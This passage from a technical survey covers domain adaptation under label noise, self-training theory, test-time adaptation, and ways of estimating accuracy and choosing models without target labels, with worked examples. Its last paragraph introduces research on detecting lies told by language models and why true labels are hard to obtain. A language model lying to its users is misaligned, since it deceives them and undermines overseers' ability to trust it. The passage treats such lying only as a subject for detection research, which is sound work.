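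*Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation With Source Label Adaptation* (2023) handles the mismatch between source and target by treating the source data as a noisily labelled version of ideal target data and cleaning the source labels. The cleaning relies on target data, and in the semi-supervised setting a few target examples have true labels.

### Small steps

Kumar and colleagues show that self-training can adapt a classifier to a gradual shift in the data. They trained a classifier to sort portraits of American high-school seniors by gender, using 2,000 labelled pictures taken between 1905 and 1935. It was right about 98% of the time on other pictures from those years, but only 75% of the time on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on these later pictures raised the accuracy on them to only 77%, whereas self-training in steps, through 14,000 unlabelled pictures from the years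 between, raised it to 84%.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers that try to keep a distance $\gamma$, the margin, between the decision boundary and the data. Suppose that each class keeps its share of the data and that no event moves further than $\rho<\gamma$ in one step. With unlimited data, the loss after the step is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L_{\text{before}}+L^*,$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind can reach on the new data. If events move by half the margin, the factor is 4. Over many steps the bound grows exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss really does double every two steps. But for a single large jump there is no bound at all. In one of their examples, a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong, and self-training on the target leaves it that way.

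Gradual self-training needed the penalty on large weights. Without it, accuracy fell back to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on slowly rotating MNIST digits. More unlabelled data did not close the gap. Moving toward the target by mixing in a growing share of target pictures did not help either, because each of those pictures still differs from the source by the full shift. For a telescope, successive nights could perhaps serve as the steps while the moon grows brighter, provided that the change from one night to the next is small compared with the margin.

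### Outvoting the wrong labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give conditions under which a single round of self-training improves on the pseudo-labels. Their training objective rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels and punishes a network for changing its prediction when someone slightly alters an image, for example by cropping it. Two images are neighbours if altering both can produce the same result. The conditions are:

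- **Few errors in every class.** The pseudo-labels are wrong for a share $\bar a$ of the worst class, and $\bar a$ is below one third.
- **Expansion.** Take any set of images that makes up at most a share $\bar a$ of its class. The set together with its neighbours must be more than three times as large, by a factor $\bar c$, or fill the whole class.
- **Separation.** At most a share $\mu$ of images can change their true class when altered.

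With $c=\min(1/\bar a,\bar c)$, the error rate of the best network under this objective is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{pseudo}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If 20% of each class has a wrong pseudo-label, the expansion factor is 5 and $\mu=1\%$, the bound is $10\%+2.5\%=12.5\%$.

The proof considers a network that repeats the wrong pseudo-labels on some set of images. Since the network must give neighbouring images the same label, it is also wrong on the set's neighbours, most of which have correct pseudo-labels. By expansion, those neighbours outnumber the original set, so the network would match more pseudo-labels if it labelled both groups correctly.

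This works only if each mislabelled region is small and well connected to the rest of its class. Stronger alterations make neighbourhoods larger but also move more images across the class boundary. In the telescope example, the two classes overlap so much that the bound never falls below the pseudo-labels' 8% error.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Yi and colleagues report results on VisDA, a benchmark with computer-rendered objects as the source and photographs as the target. Self-training raised the average accuracy over classes from 46.6% to 74.6%. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.3% to 97.1%, while accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. Both classes started far outside the range that Wei and colleagues' theorem covers, and a user could not have predicted from the starting accuracies which one self-training would improve.

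Yi and colleagues' own remedy is early-learning regularisation, which holds a network to its early predictions. They prove that a network can classify many examples correctly early in training, before it memorises their wrong pseudo-labels, and they report that the regularisation improved existing methods. But if nearly a whole class has the same wrong label, the early predictions will probably be wrong too, as with the invented X-rays.

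### A subset that might be safe

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, restate the theorem about unbounded noise and argue that it covers a narrower case than self-training in practice. The theorem assumes that every class shifts by the same amount in the same direction, that the shift is large along the line between the classes, and that training uses every target example, whereas most methods use only a selection.

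They propose selecting an example if the source classifier's confidence in its pseudo-label is at least $\tau$ and most of its neighbours have the same pseudo-label with similar confidence. To bound the noise, they assume that the probability that a pseudo-label is correct is at least the classifier's confidence minus $\beta$. For any given features, a selected pseudo-label is then wrong with probability at most $1-\tau+\beta$. This bound is 25% for $\tau=0.95$ and $\beta=0.2$, which is low enough for ordinary noise-handling methods.

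Nobody can measure $\beta$ without true labels from the target. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no source-free method can certify its pseudo-labels without some assumption of this sort. In the telescope example with a shift of 1, $\beta$ is 0.69 at a threshold of 95%, so up to 74% of the labels can be wrong at a given patchiness. Raising the threshold to 98.2% would exclude the mislabelled region, but choosing that number requires knowing the shift. Agreement among neighbours adds little here, because with a shift of 4, a typical gamma ray is surrounded by other gamma rays that the classifier labels as hadrons with high confidence.

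### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation methods keep adjusting a classifier while it is in use, using each new batch of unlabelled data. The simplest version replaces the averages that a network's batch normalisation layers stored during training with averages computed from the current batch.

In the telescope example, this amounts to subtracting the average patchiness of the batch. If the classes are equally common, the average is 1, and subtracting it removes the effect of the sky light exactly. If only 1% of the real events are gamma rays, the average is 2.96. After the subtraction, hadrons are centred near the threshold of 0, and the classifier labels 48% of them as gamma rays. Without adaptation, it would have misclassified 0.1% of the hadrons.

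Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, analysed a similar model and found the same effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, adaptation did worse than leaving the network unchanged. Their correction first trains a small module on labelled source batches with many class mixtures, so that it learns how each mixture distorts the predictions. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and by 18.1 points at 100 to 1. They also found that the average prediction over a batch is a poor sign of imbalance, because under extreme imbalance the predictions become so uncertain that their average looks balanced again.

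Another common approach, entropy minimisation, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. For predicted probabilities $p_k$, it reduces $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), the motivation is that many shifts lower a network's confidence without changing the class it predicts. When a shift does change the predicted class, the method makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. A network can also reach the minimum by assigning every input to the same class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) discusses this failure in medical imaging, and *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes how the more common of two classes can dominate the predictions for an image. According to *CAMA* (2026), the collapse starts when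 the features of corrupted images bunch together, which biases predictions towards some classes, and entropy minimisation then amplifies the bias. Its objective discourages uniform predictions and beat earlier methods in all but one of the tested combinations of network and benchmark.

### When the source labels are noisy too

The source labels in the cases so far were correct. When they are also noisy, the remedies for noise and for shift can undermine each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens with graph data, such as molecules, in *Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning*. A network that has learned wrong source labels passes its errors on to the target as pseudo-labels. Feature alignment can then pull target examples towards source examples of the wrong class. Their method trains two networks, one on learned features and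 one on the graph's structure, and each picks confident target examples for the other. It improved accuracy by up to 12.7% over earlier methods.

Small-loss filtering also becomes unreliable, because correctly labelled examples from a domain that is hard for the network have high losses too. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, studied this problem in domain generalisation, where a network trains on several labelled domains and must also work on a new one that supplies no training data, labelled or not.

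One of Wang, Liu and Plummer's datasets, VLCS, combines four collections of photographs. They applied UNICON, a filter similar to DivideMix. The examples it kept as clean came mostly from LabelMe, and it marked most of SUN09 as noise. Yet by their count, about 60% of the LabelMe images have noisy labels, compared with 43% in SUN09. Most of the images with noisy labels also show an object from another class, such as a car behind a person. The filter had apparently selected the collection that was easier to learn.

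Their other main dataset with natural noise, CHAMMI-CP, contains microscope images of cells and has noisier labels but more similar domains. The table gives accuracy averaged over familiar and unseen domains. SAGM and SWAD are domain generalisation methods that look for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. DL4ND is Wang, Liu and Plummer's proposed method.

| Training | VLCS | CHAMMI-CP |
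|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.6% | 59.8% |
| SAGM and SWAD | 89.5% | 59.9% |
| SAGM and SWAD, UNICON | 85.3% | 59.3% |
| SAGM and SWAD, UNICON balanced across domains | 88.1% | 61.6% |
| SAGM and SWAD, DL4ND | 90.3% | 61.9% |

On the cell images, none of the nine domain generalisation methods and combinations tested beat plain training by more than 0.1 points. Some did better on unseen domains but worse on familiar ones (+4 and −12 points for MIRO). On VLCS, several of the same methods still helped, so label noise does not always cancel their benefit.

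### Comparing examples across domains

DL4ND judges a suspect label by comparing the example with other domains. Within a collection of photographs, a mislabelled image may resemble lions just because it has the same sandy colours. Sketches of lions lack those colours, so an image close to them in the network's features is more likely to show a lion. The method has four steps:

1. Train briefly on the recorded labels, with or without a domain generalisation method.
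2. Fit two Gaussian curves to the losses, as DivideMix does, and trust the labels in the lower group.
3. For each class in each domain, average the features of the trusted examples.
4. Give every other example the class of the nearest average from a different domain, then resume training.

Wang, Liu and Plummer first tested DL4ND on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees, treating each angle as a domain. They flipped 30% of the labels within four pairs of easily confused digits, such as 1 and 7. A simpler method that averaged all examples and compared them within their own domain ended with 75.7% of the labels correct. If the 30% applied only to the eight digits in the pairs, about 76% were correct at the start, so the simpler method fixed almost nothing. DL4ND ended with 98.1% correct, and accuracy on unseen angles rose from 87.9% to 97.8%.

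DL4ND's largest gain across seven datasets was 12.5%, for unseen domains in Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, with 60% symmetric noise. Gains on natural noise were mostly 1 or 2 points. With artificial noise between similar classes, DL4ND improved 8 of 10 results. However, on pictures from wildlife cameras at 20% noise, it lowered the accuracy of one domain generalisation method on both familiar and unseen locations. With another method on the same pictures, accuracy rose by one point on average when the first step ran for 1,200 training iterations, but did not rise with 1,000 or 1,500.

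The method needs several labelled domains and a record of which domain each example came from. A single simulator with unlabelled real data doesn't provide these, though On/Off observations from nights with different sky brightness might. The method also needs the errors to differ between domains, because a mistake that annotators make in every domain ends up in all the trusted averages.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

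Networks that are more accurate on the source are usually more accurate on the target too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label noise can reverse this pattern. They trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of objects in satellite images, varying the network's type and width, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The region of the world was correlated with the label in the training data, but this correlation did not carry over to the target.

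| Recorded labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | complete | positive |
| 50% noise | complete | negative |
| 50% noise | incomplete | positive, but weaker than without noise |

The networks in the last row were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early in training. Noise of 50% is extreme. In a similar test with coloured digits, the correlation was positive at low noise rates and turned negative only at higher ones. Sanyal and colleagues also found evidence that the reversal occurs only when the misleading correlation is present as well as the noise.

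They explain the reversal with nuisance features, meaning features unrelated to the true class. The useful features point to the true class, so a classifier can fit a flipped label only by putting weight on nuisance features that happen to single out that example. On new source data, the contributions of many such features mostly cancel, so accuracy barely drops. The contributions stop cancelling if the target shifts the nuisance features against their weights.

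For example, suppose a linear classifier gives a positive example a score of 1 and predicts the positive class for any score above 0. It also has weights of size 0.1 on $k$ nuisance features, and the target moves each of them by an average of 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score. With 25 such features the score falls by 0.5 and the prediction survives. With 100 it falls by 2 and the prediction flips. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift flips a correct positive prediction with probability at least

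$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

provided that $C\le k\tau\gamma$. The sizes of the nuisance weights lie between $\tau$ and $M$, $\gamma$ is the average shift against them, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift in each feature and $C$ is the highest score of any example. With $k=100$, $C=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the probability is at least 99.6%.

More data can make this worse. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more flipped labels, and to fit them the classifier puts weight on more nuisance features. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, a larger training set always improved accuracy on the source, but with label noise it lowered accuracy on the target.

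The effect depends on the direction of the shift. When Sanyal and colleagues rotated the shift away from the direction that most lowers the score, the negative correlation weakened, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so it applies to the satellite results only by analogy. In the satellite data, the region may have been so easy to learn that the networks made little use of the objects themselves, which left many other features available for memorising noise.

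Estimates of target accuracy that assume a positive correlation would rank the fully fitted satellite networks in the wrong order. A user can at least check for memorisation without true labels, because a network that matches every label in a set known to contain errors has fitted the errors too.

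## Measuring accuracy and choosing models without true labels

Memorisation is a warning sign, but it does not measure how often a network is right. Users normally measure that by comparing the network's predictions with the labels of a test set. If those labels are noisy too, the measured accuracy can be too low or too high, depending on whether the network makes the same mistakes as the labels.

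Suppose a classifier with two classes is right 95% of the time, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. The classifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=86\%$. For a true accuracy $a$ and a noise rate $\rho$, the measured accuracy is

$$\tilde a=(1-\rho)\,a+\rho\,(1-a)=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,a.$$

Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%. Anyone who knows the noise rate can solve the formula for $a$ and recover the 95%.

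Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose early cases of a disease make up 10% of a test set, and annotators label all of them "healthy". A classifier that has learned this mistake from the same annotators, and makes no other, scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time. A perfect classifier scores 90%, so the test ranks it lower. A larger test set would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

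The correction formula fails here because it assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. It gives the copying classifier an accuracy of 112.5%, which is clearly impossible. But if the classifier also got another 15% of the examples wrong, the formula would give a believable 94% when the true accuracy was 75%.

### When noisy labels still rank models correctly

Choosing between models requires only ranking them by accuracy. With random symmetric noise, measured accuracy rises with true accuracy, so noisy labels rank models correctly on average. At noise rate $\rho$, the measured gap between two models is the true gap times $1-2\rho$ for two classes, or $1-K\rho/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. With two classes and 10% noise, detecting the same true difference takes about 1.6 times as many labels as with clean labels. At 40% noise, it takes 25 times as many.

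The order can change if the noise affects one class more than the other. In this example, half of the data points are positive, 30% of the positives are labeled "negative", and 10% of the negatives are labeled "positive".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives classified correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Negatives classified correctly | 85% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Accuracy on noisy labels | 73.0% | 73.6% |
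| Balanced accuracy on noisy labels | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Model A is better, but it is strongest on the class with the less reliable labels. Balanced accuracy restores the correct ranking, and a result of Menon and colleagues implies that it does so under any class-conditional noise. Ranking models by ordinary accuracy requires the noise rates, which the Dawid-Skene method can estimate if several independent labellers have marked each example.

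### Stopping without clean data

The same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop training. A user can hold out some of the noisy data and stop when accuracy on the held-out data peaks, as Ma and colleagues did in their medical benchmark.

Without held-out data, one can stop training when the network matches a share $1-\rho$ of its training labels, for example 60% at a noise rate $\rho$ of 40%. This assumes that the noise rate is known and that the network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. If the classes overlap, training stops too late, because a network that has learned everything useful still matches fewer than 60% of the labels.

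*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop training that needs neither held-out data nor a noise rate. The rule counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next. This count falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises again when it starts to memorise exceptions, so training stops at the first low point. None of these rules protects against a systematic error.

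### Different worlds, the same data

Noisy test labels give some information about the real examples, but with a simulator there may be no labels for real data at all. The earlier classifier flags 80% of simulated positives and 10% of simulated negatives, so it is right on 85% of the balanced simulation. It flags 31% of the real events. In this simplified example, being flagged or not is the only feature. The table shows four possible cases.

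| World | Positives among flagged events | Positives among other events | Accuracy on real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 77% | 9% | 87% |
| Covariate shift | 89% | 18% | 84% |
| Every prediction right | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Every prediction wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The labelled simulation and the unlabelled real data are identical in all four worlds. Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in each world, so it is wrong in at least three.

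Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result. The target accuracy of every possible classifier is identifiable if and only if the target posterior is. One direction is simple, since the posterior determines how often any classifier errs. For the other, suppose that two different posteriors $\eta$ and $\eta'$ fit the available data. Take the classifier that predicts "negative" wherever $\eta$ is larger and "positive" wherever $\eta'$ is larger. Its error rate is higher in the first world than in the second by

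$$\int\big|\eta(x)-\eta'(x)\big|\,p_t(x)\,dx,$$

which is above zero. Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. A particular classifier can be an exception if the differences between the two posteriors happen to cancel.

Low source error and good feature alignment don't remove this uncertainty. The bounds of Mehra and colleagues imply that the target error still depends on how much the source and target labelling disagree, and measuring that disagreement requires target labels.

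### Weighting the validation errors

Every estimator therefore needs an assumption that rules out the other possibilities. Importance-weighted validation assumes covariate shift and overlapping features. It computes the classifier's errors on labelled source examples and weights each one by the density ratio $w(x)$, as in weighted training.

A few large weights can make the estimate unstable. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reduce this problem with a method called deep embedded validation, or DEV. It computes the weights from a network's features and uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average more than 1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, and DEV corrects the estimate accordingly:

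$$\hat R=\overline{w\ell}-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}\,(\bar w-1).$$

In the earlier example with faint and bright images, the true error rate on real data was 18.5%. Suppose a validation sample of 1,000 happens to contain 120 bright images instead of 100. The plain weighted estimate is then 22.1%. The average weight is 1.18 and the fraction in the formula is 0.20, so DEV subtracts 3.6 points and gets 18.5%. However, because DEV divides by the variance of the weights, the score can become enormous if the weights are nearly all equal.

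### Confidence and disagreement

Another approach uses the classifier's own confidence. If it is 90% confident on average, one might estimate its accuracy at 90%, but this requires accurate probabilities on the target, and networks are often overconfident there. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a threshold:

1. On labelled source data, find the threshold at which the share of examples with lower confidence equals the classifier's error rate.
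2. On unlabelled target data, report the share of examples below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

If a classifier is wrong on 10% of the source examples, and 10% of the source examples have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the target examples fall below that threshold, the classifier's estimated accuracy on the target is 75%. The classifier is right on some examples below the threshold and wrong on some above it. The method assumes these two groups are the same size on the target, as they are on the source.

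A third estimator trains two networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how often they disagree on the target data. It assumes that this rate is close to a single network's error rate, so it misses errors the networks share.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for networks calibrated on source data. In the last two rows, the classes are the same but contain new kinds of animals or objects.

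| Target data | Average confidence | Weighted validation | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews, other reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the best method in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most uses, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled data that a case belongs in the last row. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model where the only change on the target is that a misleading feature agrees with the true class less often. If the range of the useful feature also shrinks, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

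These methods can fail badly, as in the previous section's telescope example, where light from the night sky makes every image patchier. The figures follow from the example's two bell curves.

| Extra patchiness | True error rate | Weighted validation | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 49% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With the largest shift, the classifier confidently labels nearly every gamma ray a hadron, so both estimates look better as its accuracy falls sharply. Two networks trained on the same simulation would also agree on nearly every image.

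### How benchmark gains shrink

Choosing among adapted models requires only a score that ranks them correctly, but even such a score has proved hard to find. Many researchers avoided the problem for years by using the target labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers, 35 of which had official code. The code for 30 of those 35 chose settings by accuracy on the target labels, which the methods were supposed not to need.

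Musgrave and colleagues then re-ran 20 published methods under equal conditions. On the OfficeHome task with the largest gain, papers from 2021 had reported an average gain of 32.5 points over a network trained only on source data; in the re-run, it was 12.7 points. The largest gain over domain-adversarial training fell from 20.3 points to 7.9. These smaller gains still depended on target labels, which they used to choose the settings.

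Choosing models without target labels reduced accuracy much more. In adaptation from MNIST to MNIST-M, the best available model was about 95% accurate. Selecting by DEV gave a model with 67% accuracy, even after Musgrave and colleagues had discarded models that did poorly on the source. Selecting by a measure that rewards confident but varied predictions gave one with 54%. Selecting by a third measure, which rewards tightly clustered features, gave one with 10%, no better than guessing. A network can score highly on this last measure by mapping every image to the same cluster.

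Later work found better scores, but no reliable one. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared eight scores on a million saved models and found that a simple baseline was often the best. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) was more encouraging, as its best combination of score and adaptation method closed 70% of the gap between a 63.5% baseline and the 72.4% achievable with target labels.

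*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to text, tables and brain signals, and measured how strongly each score correlates with target accuracy.

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.56 |
| MixVal (consistency on blended examples) | 0.34 |
| DEV, prediction entropy, neighbourhood density | 0.06 or less |

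Some adaptation methods lost up to 10% accuracy when Lalou and colleagues chose models using the best label-free score instead of target labels. Even this comparison is optimistic, because they used average target accuracy to decide which score suited each method.

Circular validation, the best of the scores, adapts a model from source to target and predicts the target labels. It then adapts back, using those predictions as labels, and checks whether it recovers the original source labels. It can't detect when adaptation swaps two classes. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, the alignment gets every target label wrong, but adapting back reverses the swap, so the score is 100%. In the benchmark, models with a circular score near 1 had target accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%.

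### Choosing a model for medical images

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested the whole process on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. They trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods and applied 13 label-free scores. The table shows balanced accuracy on the target, averaged over 11 source-target pairs.

| How the model was chosen | Balanced accuracy |
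|---|---|
| Best label-free score for each pair, known only in hindsight | 78.2% |
| Average of the predictions of all the models that the scores chose | 78.0% |
| True labels for 25 brain scans, or 5% of the other validation images | 79.5% |
| True labels for all validation images | 84.5% |

A score that worked in one case often failed in another. When models were adapted from one kind of retinal image to another, one score had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 among models from one adaptation method and −0.42 among those from another. Adaptation could also lower accuracy when the score led to a poor choice of model. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, the adapted model selected using the same score had 76.2% accuracy, while the unadapted model selected that way had 84.2%.

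Part of the gap to 84.5% may be luck. Each brain-scan validation set has only about 100 scans, and Xiong and colleagues chose the best of roughly 1,500 models using the same scans on which they reported its accuracy. With that many models, some will score a few points above their true accuracy by chance.

Models can also be chosen by how well they agree with the other candidates. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares methods that choose a model without target labels. On wildlife camera pictures, picking the model that agreed most with the candidates' combined predictions came within 0.9 points of the best model, while picking by source accuracy fell 9.8 points short. But a consensus can be wrong. On one pair of X-ray datasets, Xiong and colleagues' averaged predictions reached only 55.1%, while choosing a model with a few true labels gave 80.5%. Source accuracy can also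 mislead, because when models memorise label noise, higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy.

### What a few true labels buy

Measuring accuracy directly takes surprisingly few labels. For a true accuracy $a$, the number of random target examples needed to get within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence is about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating an accuracy of 90% with a margin of 3 points takes 384 labels, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,460. These numbers don't depend on how many examples the classifier will be used on, the kind of shift or how the classifier works. The labels must be correct, and the labeled examples must be a random sample of the target data.

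Rare classes require a different sampling plan. If 1% of the examples are positive, 384 random ones contain about four positives, too few to measure what share of positives the classifier finds. Labelling separate random samples of flagged and unflagged examples helps, but finding a few missed positives among a very large number of unflagged examples still takes many labels.

Comparing two models can take fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two binary classifiers disagree on 5% of the examples, we label a random 100 of those, and the first classifier is right on 60. It is then more accurate by an estimated $0.05\times(0.6-0.4)=1$ percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1 point. A random sample of 100 from all the examples would have contained only about five disagreements.

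### Adding a model's judgements

A model can judge many more examples than people can label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two without assuming that the model is right. Let $c$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $\hat c$ be the judge's verdict on the same answer. With $N$ unlabelled examples and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated accuracy is

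$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat c_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-\hat c_j).$$

The first term is the accuracy according to the judge, and the second corrects the judge's average error. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as both samples come from the target. A good judge makes it more precise. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and the judge gives wrong verdicts on 4% of its answers, equally often in each direction. With plenty of unlabelled examples, 171 true labels then give the same precision as 384 without the judge. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the answers, matching that precision takes 427 true labels, more than without the judge.

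A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. The number of true labels needed is then multiplied by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

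The limit comes from the judge's own mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge answers it and marks any different answer as wrong. Its verdict is then wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. If the judge and the model are each right 90% of the time, $r^2$ is at most 0.44, which reduces the 384 labels to 213. It reaches this maximum when they never make the same mistake, and shared mistakes make the saving smaller. The limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists.

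*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a judge approves 92% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and approves 85% of all answers. The model's accuracy is then $(0.85-0.30)/(0.92-0.30)=89\%$. If the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the accuracy could range from 90% down to 87%. Reporting this range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number does, but the limits on the judge's error rates must come from true labels or an assumption.

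### Prediction sets under shift

A classifier can also express its uncertainty about each example by giving a set of possible classes. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true class with a given probability, such as 90%. It scores each class by how poorly the class fits the example. It then computes the scores of the true classes in a labelled calibration sample and sets a threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. The set for a new example contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

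The guarantee requires calibration data from the same distribution as the new examples, and it holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model has memorised 90% of the population and always fails on the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage while missing the true class for all of the other 10%, which are the cases where a warning would be useful.

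One could instead require 90% coverage for every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that source labels and unlimited unlabelled target data are not enough to do this efficiently under an arbitrary shift. The proof also uses two worlds with the same observable data. In the telescope example, gamma rays never look patchy in the first world but often do in the second. The set for a patchy image should therefore contain only "hadron" in the first world, but must often include "gamma ray" too in the second. A method that can't tell the worlds apart has to include both classes to guarantee coverage, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first world.

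True labels from the target solve the problem at a predictable cost. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$ in each of $K$ classes, with overall confidence $1-\delta$, the method of Han and colleagues needs at least

$$m=\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labelled examples per class before it can exclude anything. For ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, that is 57 per class. With fewer, it includes the class in every set, which is safe but useless. If a class makes up 1% of the target, finding 57 examples of it takes about 5,700 random labels. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

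Zhou and colleagues instead split a small labelled target sample in half. They train a second model on one half to predict where the original classifier fails, and calibrate the prediction sets on the other. The average coverage is guaranteed even if the second model is poor, because it wasn't trained on the calibration examples. A good second model makes the sets larger where the classifier is unreliable and smaller elsewhere.

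### Real labels and simulations in a sky survey

A small set of true labels can also improve the classifier itself. In *J-PAS*, López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026) did this for the J-PAS survey, which measures the brightness of objects in the sky through 54 narrow colour filters. Their classifier separates stars, galaxies, and nearby and distant quasars, which are the bright centres of galaxies with active black holes. They simulated data by converting about 1.5 million real spectra from another project, DESI, into the measurements that J-PAS would have made. Their training set also included about 15,000 real J-PAS objects with true labels.

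They first trained a network on the simulations. They then froze its last part, which draws the boundaries between classes, and retrained the earlier part on the real objects. The retraining moves the features of real objects into the right regions and keeps the boundaries, which the network had learned from far more examples. The table gives results on 14,777 other real objects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the four classes.

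| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for distant quasars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations only | 91.7% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Real objects only | 95.0% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Simulations, then real objects | 95.2% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The simulations added almost nothing to overall accuracy but helped with distant quasars, which make up less than 2% of the objects. The network trained on simulations mistook 1.2% of simulated stars and 9.2% of real stars for distant quasars. Retraining it with real labels lowered the rate for real stars to 0.9%. Since stars far outnumber distant quasars, the original error would have filled a list of quasar candidates with stars.

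Besides the 15,000 true labels in the training set, López-Cano and colleagues used about as many in a validation set to choose the settings, and needed those in the test set to measure the gain. All these labels came from objects that DESI had selected for observation, so the measured accuracy may not hold for the rest of the J-PAS catalogue.

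## Detectors of AI misbehaviour, where the truth is often unknown

Researchers who study lies told by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no source of true labels comparable to the spectra that the J-PAS team could take from another survey. Most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and a transcript doesn't show what the model believes. Researchers therefore stage lies to get training examples, but these don't match lies in ordinary use. They also infer the labels from indirect evidence, which makes the labels noisy.

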